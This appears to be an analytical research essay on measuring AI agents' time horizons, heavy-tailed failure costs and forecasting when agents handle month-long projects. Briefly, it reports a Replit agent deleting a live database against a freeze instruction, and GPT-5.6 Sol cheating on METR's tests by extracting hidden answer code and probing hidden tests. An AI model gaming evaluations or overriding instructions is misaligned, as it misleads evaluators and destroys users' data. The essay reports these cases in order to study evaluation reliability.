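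At the same time, they see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. Their examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company said that false claims in Google's AI search had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These examples are poor evidence about the tail of agents' failure costs, since both systems produced text instead of carrying out tasks. Even if the distribution of costs stayed the same, more incidents would typically produce a larger maximum loss. With α = 1.2, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about three times as large.

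Trout and colleagues conclude only that the distribution of losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme ones. They call for a shared database that would include estimated costs. One obstacle is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents lies in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI.

They also warn that failures may not be independent, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If a faulty update cost each of 10,000 businesses $1,000, the combined loss would be $10 million, although no single business had an extreme loss. An insurer that relies on records of separate claims could therefore underestimate its total risk.

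*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price agents' risk despite the lack of claims. It matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one of its loss categories and used a smaller set of events with known costs to check that its assumed costs were plausible. It does not estimate how often real agents cause claims.

Knowing the dollar loss from each of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue would not be enough to show whether the mean loss is finite. If all 44 losses came from a power-law tail with α = 1.2, the standard error of the estimated α would be about 0.18, too large to establish that α is above 1, as a finite mean requires. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 144 losses, all from the tail.

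### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

When tests contain no severe failures, evaluators can still measure how close a model came to one. A prompt that almost always gets a safe answer may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured p for each test prompt, then applied extreme value theory to the highest values to forecast p for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

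They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that at high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolated it. If one prompt in n has a probability of at least Q(n), the method implies that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose −ln Q is 12 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −ln Q by 2/3, so the forecast is 5.3 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 3.6 for the riskiest in 100,000. As probabilities, the two test values are 0.0006% and 0.03%, and the two forecasts are 0.5% and 3%.

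Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a lognormal to −ln p for all the test prompts. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Prompts tested | Prompts in the forecast | Error, extreme value method | Error, lognormal |
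|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a specific harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one such answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest chance of a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Of the forecasts of the highest chance of a harmful answer, 72% were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others were probably wrong by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

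Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less compute, by steering a model towards such answers and correcting for the steering.

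Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse forecasts when they later applied the method, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, to real user prompts that a public data set marks as toxic. Using 44 test prompts at a time, they measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently more predictable. The test was harsh, because 44 prompts is less than half the number in the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used.

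Schwarzer and Niekum identify two reasons for underestimates. The scores may have a heavier tail than the straight line implies, as they would under a Pareto distribution, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including at least one of these attacks, and a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance. A curve fitted only to the ordinary prompts could not show how the model would respond to the attacks.

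Forecasts can also be too high. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 50,000, they overestimated it on average for four of five measures, including response length. They propose training models to make the forecasts more accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared error to about a third.

All of this work assumes that the test represents the prompts the model will later receive, or at least that developers can sample those prompts for training. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, and they extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. The method also forecasts only the chance of a behavior, so to estimate an agent's expected loss, an evaluator would still need to know how much damage the behavior causes when the agent has real permissions.

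### Length, autonomy and limits

The public records do not show whether failures do more damage on longer tasks. Some serious failures happen during routine work, such as the cleanup that deleted a founder's files. Trout and colleagues also cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an expensive mistake, but this alone does not necessarily make the tail of the loss distribution heavier. If every hour of work carries the same small chance of a Pareto-distributed loss, a task ten times as long is about ten times as likely to cause a loss above any high threshold, but the tail exponent stays the same.

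Working for longer without supervision could change the exponent. Suppose the damage from a mistake grows exponentially at rate g until someone notices it, and the time to notice it is exponentially distributed with rate d. The chance that the damage exceeds x is then proportional to x^(−d/g), a power law with α = d/g. If the damage doubles every day and people take two days on average to notice it, α is 0.72 and the expected damage is infinite. If they take one day on average, α is 1.44 and the expected damage is finite. Real damage rarely grows this steadily, but the calculation shows why the time between checks may matter more than the length of the task.

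The cost of a failure probably also depends on how much the agent can access. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach grew as the organization's size to the power 1.3, so doubling the size multiplied the maximum by about 2.5. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to one customer's file can do less harm than one with access to the whole database. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set minimum standards for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires.

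A firm limit on losses removes the far end of the tail. The table again covers failures that cost at least $100. It shows their average cost under such a limit and the number of observed failures needed to estimate that average with a standard error of 10%.

| Limit per failure | Average cost, α = 1.2 | Failures needed, α = 1.2 | Average cost, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $285 | 76 | $432 |
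| $10,000 | $401 | 510 | $1,094 |
| $100,000 | $474 | 2,700 | $2,414 |
| $1 million | $521 | 14,500 | $5,050 |
| None | $600 | Infinite variance | Infinite |

With α = 1.2, lowering the limit from $1 million to $10,000 reduces the average cost by less than a quarter, but the evaluator needs only about 1/28 as many failures to measure that average. With α = 0.7, the same change reduces the average cost by almost 80%. Tight limits are therefore most valuable when the exponent is low or unknown.

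These figures assume that the limit covers all the damage from a failure, which is hard to arrange. An agent limited to $100 per payment can still make 1,000 payments, so a spending limit needs to apply to the total. A limit on an insurer's payout does not reduce the damage, because the customer or the victim bears the remaining cost.

Limits on irreversible actions make mistakes easier to correct. If a company keeps a backup that the agent cannot delete, and the database is lost, the company loses roughly the time needed to restore it and any work done since the last copy. A backup cannot undo the publication of private records, so the company would need to forbid such actions or require a person's approval first.

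## Which tasks are counted, and with what weight

A few long tasks can account for most of the total work, just as a few severe failures can account for most of an agent's losses. An agent that completes 90% of a company's tasks may therefore complete much less than 90% of its work. The size of the gap depends on how task lengths are distributed.

### Shares of tasks and shares of hours

Suppose human times follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum x₀ of 15 minutes. The share of tasks longer than L is (x₀/L)^α. Weighting each task by its length lowers the exponent by 1, so these tasks' share of the total hours is (x₀/L)^(α − 1). When L is 16 hours, x₀/L is 1/64, so tasks longer than 16 hours make up 1/512 of all tasks (0.2%) but 1/8 of the hours (12.5%).

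The gap can also be large for a lognormal distribution. Weighting by hours multiplies the median by e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of log duration, and leaves σ unchanged. If the median task takes one hour and σ is 1.5, half of all hours go into tasks longer than 9.5 hours. Tasks longer than 16 hours make up 3% of tasks and 36% of hours.

An agent's success rate can use either weighting. If f(t) is the probability density of human times and S(t) is the success curve, then

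success per task = ∫ S(t) f(t) dt,

success weighted by hours = ∫ t S(t) f(t) dt / ∫ t f(t) dt.

The table shows both formulas applied to the agent from the comparison of success curves, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

| | Pareto, α = 1.5, minimum 15 minutes | Lognormal, median 1 hour, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a task | 45 minutes | 3.1 hours |
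| Tasks over 16 hours, share of tasks | 0.2% | 3% |
| Tasks over 16 hours, share of hours | 12.5% | 36% |
| Agent's success per task | 93% | 86% |
| Agent's success weighted by hours | 79% | 58% |

Under the lognormal, the agent fails on 14% of tasks, but those tasks contain 42% of the work. A manager who wants to know how often the agent will finish a delegated task needs the success rate per task, while an economist estimating how much human work agents could do needs the rate weighted by hours.

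Even the second rate does not measure the labor an agent saves, because a person may be able to use half of a failed attempt, and checking a successful one takes time. In its January note, METR warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each failure will take more labor to fix. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

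Weighting by hours makes the estimate less precise because a few long tasks carry much of the weight. With this lognormal, the effective sample size is n/e^(σ²), so a random sample of 200 tasks is roughly as informative as 21 equally weighted tasks. With the Pareto, the effective sample size grows only as about n^(2/3). Evaluators can reduce this problem by sampling more of the long tasks and then weighting each length by its real share of the work, if they know that share.

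METR also weights its tasks, but by how similar they are instead of how long they take. Its 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and an agent that solves one task in a family is likely to solve the others. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR therefore weights each family by the square root of its size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

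### How long paid projects take

Benchmarks built from paid work give some idea of how real task lengths vary. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200 and the mean about $630.

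If project durations are lognormal with that median and mean, the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is 1.36. About 18% of projects would then take more than 40 hours, and they would account for 67% of the total time. Under the same assumption, prices are slightly more uneven, with a log standard deviation of 1.5. The index covers only self-contained projects that a freelancer can deliver as files.

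When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These overall rates do not show whether success varies with project length. Claude Fable 5.2 would have done about 6% of the work, measured in hours, if it had completed the shortest 41.3% of projects, and about 87% if it had completed the longest 41.3%. Both extremes are unlikely, but narrowing the range would require results broken down by project length.

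OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. People working in these occupations wrote them, so the lengths partly reflect what the writers thought would make a good test.

Longer or more expensive work is not always harder for agents. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. When the two are uncorrelated, weighting jobs by price does not change the average success rate. METR's author expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and could not explain the result.

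The lengths of real tasks may also change as agents improve. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long each of 7,524 code changes to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an engineer without AI. For 41 core contributors, it then added up the estimates for each day's work. The share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. These daily totals do not show how long individual tasks were. Epoch AI also cautions that without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently. A distribution of task lengths from before agents were available may therefore be a poor guide to the work people will give them.

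### Tasks of the same length can be very different

Whether an agent can complete a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. METR found that agents' horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but their horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception.

Suppose half of a company's tasks at every length are software tasks, on which the agent has the 16-hour horizon used above, and the other half are computer-use tasks, on which its horizon is 64 times shorter, or 15 minutes. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 2 hours, the geometric mean of the two. Its 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours on the software tasks alone. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on at least 60% of the computer-use tasks, which it can do only when they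 are very short.

Data from AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on the tasks staff give them than on METR's. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, whereas agents on METR's suite work without such help.

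*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which would make the estimates from METR's chart roughly 9 and 6 hours.

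This comparison probably overstates how far METR's own measurements are from real use. Naam compared the internal figures with values extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than with horizons that METR had measured for the same models. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.8, this alone would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7, which is still much smaller than a factor of 33.

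The rest of the gap could come from how METR selects tasks. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can score, while staff at an AI company may delegate work that depends on earlier conversations or has no clear test of success. METR says that AI companies train their models extensively on automatically scored problems, so any benchmark made of such problems is likely to overstate performance on real work. METR also mostly builds tasks that agents cannot yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. This keeps the benchmark informative, but it could make agents look better or worse than they would on a random sample of work.

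### The long end of METR's suite

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks listed at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Five of those 31 are listed at 16 hours or more, and none at more than 30.

With the new tasks, the same models have different measured horizons. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures are METR's published estimates, except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from Cotra.

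| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16) | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

METR also moved to new software for running the tests, but found that this explained a relatively small share of the changes. It concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

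Doubling the number of long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than five times the central estimate and the lower end is less than half of it.

These intervals are lopsided because of how METR calculates them. It creates many data sets by randomly drawing task families, tasks and runs from the original data, with repeats, and fits the success curve to each. When a data set happens to include few of the long tasks that the agent failed, the fitted curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. Data sets with extra failures lower the horizon by less, because the agent's many successes on shorter tasks limit how far the curve can move.

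Only five tasks take at least 16 hours, so each one changes the success rate at those lengths by 20 percentage points. An agent that solved four of the five could have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, even if the tasks were independent and each result was certain. From those tasks alone, METR could not tell whether such an agent's 50% horizon was above or below 16 hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

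### Eleven hours or 270

When a suite has so few hard tasks, a few disputed runs can also change a horizon a lot. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 228 tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

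| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Because METR discarded the runs, it had no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

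None of the three methods cleanly measures what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for finding flaws in the test. Discarding these runs would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding them would remove mostly failures and make the estimated horizon too long. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

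METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

### Newer tests with longer tasks

METR has since relied on other kinds of evidence. In a November summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. A single demanding task can show a clear improvement between models, but not how success changes with task length.

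Newer horizons come from the longer suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week (40 hours). That is longer than any task in the 228-task suite. The result depends on how accurately experts estimated the lengths of tasks that nobody has timed.

In one of the suite's open-ended tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's use, and staff judged the designs. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the required standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but METR did not consider any of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite has too few of these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving at them, but the results suggest that a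 one-week horizon applies only to some kinds of week-long work.

### Why the trend is more certain than any single horizon

METR defends its method mainly by arguing that the growth rate can be accurate even if individual horizons are not. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in January that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author also argued that it makes little difference to the trend whether OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

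A calculation using only the first and last models shows why. GPT-2 came out about seven years before Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the horizon doubled about 16.4 times, or once every 5.1 months. If it was three seconds, the horizon doubled 13.8 times, or once every 6.1 months. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth. Fitting a line that includes the models in between would reduce the effect further.

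Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was a little over twice as long. The same sixfold error in either figure could turn that increase into a large decrease or make it look several times larger. Errors that affect both models equally would matter less, and METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

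The defence is weaker when the choice of tasks affects old and new models differently. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models and their confidence intervals overlap. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but METR had reused the old horizon estimates for the three earliest models.

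A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the growth rate either. If agents' horizons were always 30 times shorter on a company's own tasks than on benchmarks, they would still double just as often. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence about a long-term growth rate, especially if staff began delegating harder tasks as the agents improved. Giving each new model the same delegated tasks would show whether the agents or the tasks had changed.

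## Extrapolating to projects of weeks and months

Forecasts of when agents will handle month-long projects usually extend the growth trend in time horizons, but that trend comes mostly from tasks that take people less than 30 hours. The forecast date also depends more on how reliable the agent must be than on how long the project is.

### From a trend line to a date

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which implies exponential growth. If horizons double every D months, they will grow from h to a longer horizon H in

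D · log₂(H/h) months.

The time horizon of models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to forecast a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They cautioned that the trend might change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

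Growth has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A rough extrapolation from o3 gives a horizon of about 13 hours by late November 2026 at the older rate, or about 42 hours at the newer one. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reportedly have horizons of about a work week, or 40 hours. This favors the faster rate, although METR has changed its tasks since it tested o3, and the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates.

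Individual forecasts have been less steady than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. In March, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The reported 40 hours is between Cotra's two forecasts.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that the human times for the easier SWE-bench tasks may be too short, which would make growth look faster than it was.

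The recent acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and AI companies have focused their training. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that horizons for computer use were doubling about as fast as those for software, but the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20 months.

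### How much reliability adds

If the leading 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR's suite reached its limit, then a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take 14 months if horizons double every four months and 24 months if they double every seven. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 gives nearly the same dates.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would fail on half of its month-long tasks. To succeed on 99% of them, it needs a 99% horizon of 167 hours. Under the success curves compared earlier, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon for a constant hazard, 312 times for the log-logistic and about 1,160 times for the Weibull. Reaching 99% reliability therefore requires a further 6.1, 8.3 or 10.2 doublings of the 50% horizon, respectively.

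| Success rate on 167-hour tasks | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80%, log-logistic | 5.9 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 99%, constant hazard | 9.5 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 99%, log-logistic | 11.7 | Spring 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 99%, Weibull | 13.6 | Late 2030 | Spring 2034 |

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that requiring 99% reliability would shorten a horizon about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. That figure comes from a log-logistic curve with β = 1.

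These calculations assume that the ratio between the two horizons stays the same as agents improve. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, which supports this assumption. But nobody has measured the 99% horizon well enough to check.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters more when the target is further away. Doubling times of 104 and 158 days, the two ends of the interval, give dates for 50% success on month-long tasks that differ by six months. For 99% success under the log-logistic, the dates differ by 21 months.

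A 99% success rate may be too strict a standard for month-long projects, since organizations cancel a substantial share of their own. It makes more sense for work that is hard to check or dangerous to get wrong. For many other projects, 80% may be enough, and at that rate the choice of curve changes the forecast date by only a few months.

The gap between benchmarks and real work may delay the dates further. If agents' horizons are 33 times shorter on a company's own tasks than on benchmarks, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data, they need five more doublings to reach the same horizon on those tasks. That would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one, if the gap doesn't widen.

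### When nobody knows how long the project is

So far the project has taken exactly 167 hours of human time, but a real project has only a plan. If a plan of 167 hours is as uncertain as experts' estimates for METR's tasks, with a log spread of 1.05, the project's actual length is below

167 · e^(1.28 × 1.05) ≈ 640 hours

nine times out of ten. To have at least an even chance on nine projects in ten, an agent therefore needs a 50% horizon of about 640 hours. This adds 1.9 doublings, or 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. Under the log-logistic with β = 0.8, such an agent would succeed on about 72% of all these projects.

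This extrapolation assumes that the spread in METR's tasks, all of which take 30 hours or less, also holds for projects that take a month. The evidence from human projects is mixed. In the large sample of IT projects, 10.6% more than doubled in cost, so covering nine in ten would take only slightly more than one doubling. But those figures are for costs rather than hours, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

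A heavier tail affects budgets much more than dates. Suppose the agent's 50% horizon must cover 99 projects in 100. If lengths are lognormal, the horizon must rise from 640 hours to about 1,900. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5 beyond 640 hours, it must rise to about 3,000. The difference of more than 1,000 hours is only 0.6 doublings, or less than three months at the faster rate, but a budget has to cover all the extra hours.

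The number of doublings needed also depends on what the buyer wants. Under the log-logistic, an agent that must succeed on 99% of projects on average needs only about 0.6 more doublings if project lengths vary around the plan than if every project takes exactly 167 hours. Even that figure may count some of the uncertainty twice, because METR fits its success curves to human times that already contain estimation errors.

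### A tenfold increase can be a large or a small step

The forecast treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty. But on Nguyen and Fithian's curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from 16 hours to 167 is also roughly a tenfold increase, and nobody knows which of those two increases it resembles.

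Suppose agents' underlying ability grows steadily and their horizons currently double every four months. Growing from 30 hours to 167 hours takes 2.5 doublings, or about 10 months. The same growth would take 5 months if difficulty rises only half as fast with each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours, and 20 months if difficulty rises twice as fast.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated agents' ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability more closely than it tracks the length of tasks that agents can do. Ability and task length agree as long as difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this will hold for longer tasks. They do not dispute the exponential growth seen so far.

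Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, in the way that each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't show that agents improve by equal amounts in equal times. The line can still be used to forecast when they will complete month-long tasks if it stays straight, and whether it will is an empirical question.

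Such lines can mislead badly in other domains. Epoch AI's essay cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that a similar analysis of chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR's comparison of domains included questions about videos, with the length of the video as the measure of task length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those between 30 and 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because the length of a video is a poor measure of how hard the question is. METR concluded that a time horizon might not be a suitable measure for this domain.

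### Growth paths that fit the same data

Even if difficulty rises evenly, growth in ability may speed up or slow down. Moss fitted four growth paths to METR's data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In one, horizons grew exponentially at a steady rate; in two, growth accelerated; and in one, it levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. On the path that levelled off, horizons almost never reached a month.

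METR defends the exponential trend because it fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, and because there is no sign of a slowdown. The longer horizons reported in 2026 are also evidence against an early plateau, but they cannot rule out a later one. Growth could slow if the recent acceleration came largely from companies devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, since that share cannot rise forever.

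A small change in the growth rate is hard to detect at first but has large effects later. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The table shows the time from a 16-hour horizon to 50% and 99% success on month-long tasks. The 99% figures use the log-logistic curve.

| r | 50% success (3.4 doublings) | 99% success (11.7 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
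| 0.9 | 12 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 14 months | 47 months |
| 1.1 | 15 months | 82 months |

After three doublings, the path with r = 0.9 is only about a month ahead of steady exponential growth. METR could easily miss this difference, because its estimates of individual horizons have errors of a factor of two or more. But the doubling times on this path add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

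A similar parameter, how difficult each further doubling becomes, strongly affects the AI Futures Project's forecasts. According to METR's January note, changing this parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050 in the project's model. The project had little data for choosing its value.

The note also gives an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon at every date, so it could never produce such an AI. The METR author considers this a good argument, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would begin.

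The 50% horizon of an AI that matches people also depends on which people it matches. An AI that equalled the success rate of METR's contractors at every task length would have a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. An AI would have an infinite horizon only if it succeeded at least half the time on every task that some skilled person can complete, however long.

AI could also speed up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model. Lifland, Halstead and their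 colleagues all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027.

This is evidence that r is below 1, at least for a while. But it depends heavily on one assessment of one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also have not determined why their model was wrong.

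### Whether long projects split into short ones

An AI agent may not need a month-long horizon to contribute to a month-long project. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can hardly work together on fixing one failing test, but a month-long software project can have separate teams for the checkout page and the inventory system. Projects that take years of labor almost always have milestones and many contributors. If this pattern holds fully, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others.

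Cotra doubts that it will hold fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Epoch AI similarly objects in its essay that splitting work into very short tasks leaves each one dependent on context from the others and makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure.

Splitting a project into parts makes its total length more predictable if the parts' durations are independent. Suppose a 167-hour plan consists of 20 equal parts, each with a log spread of 1.05. The average total is about 290 hours, the same as for a single project with that spread, but nine projects in ten take less than about 410 hours instead of 640. If one late part delays several others, much of this benefit disappears. If these knock-on delays are strong enough, the total can have a heavier tail than a single lognormal task.

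How much agents benefit from splitting a project depends on how well someone can check each part. Under the log-logistic with β = 0.8, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 13% chance of completing a 167-hour task in one attempt, but a 63% chance of completing one of 20 equal parts, each 8.35 hours long. With perfect checks and independent retries, it would finish all 20 parts after about 32 attempts on average. If the check passes one in ten of the bad results, about 6% of the accepted parts are faulty, and the chance that all 20 are sound is only 31%.

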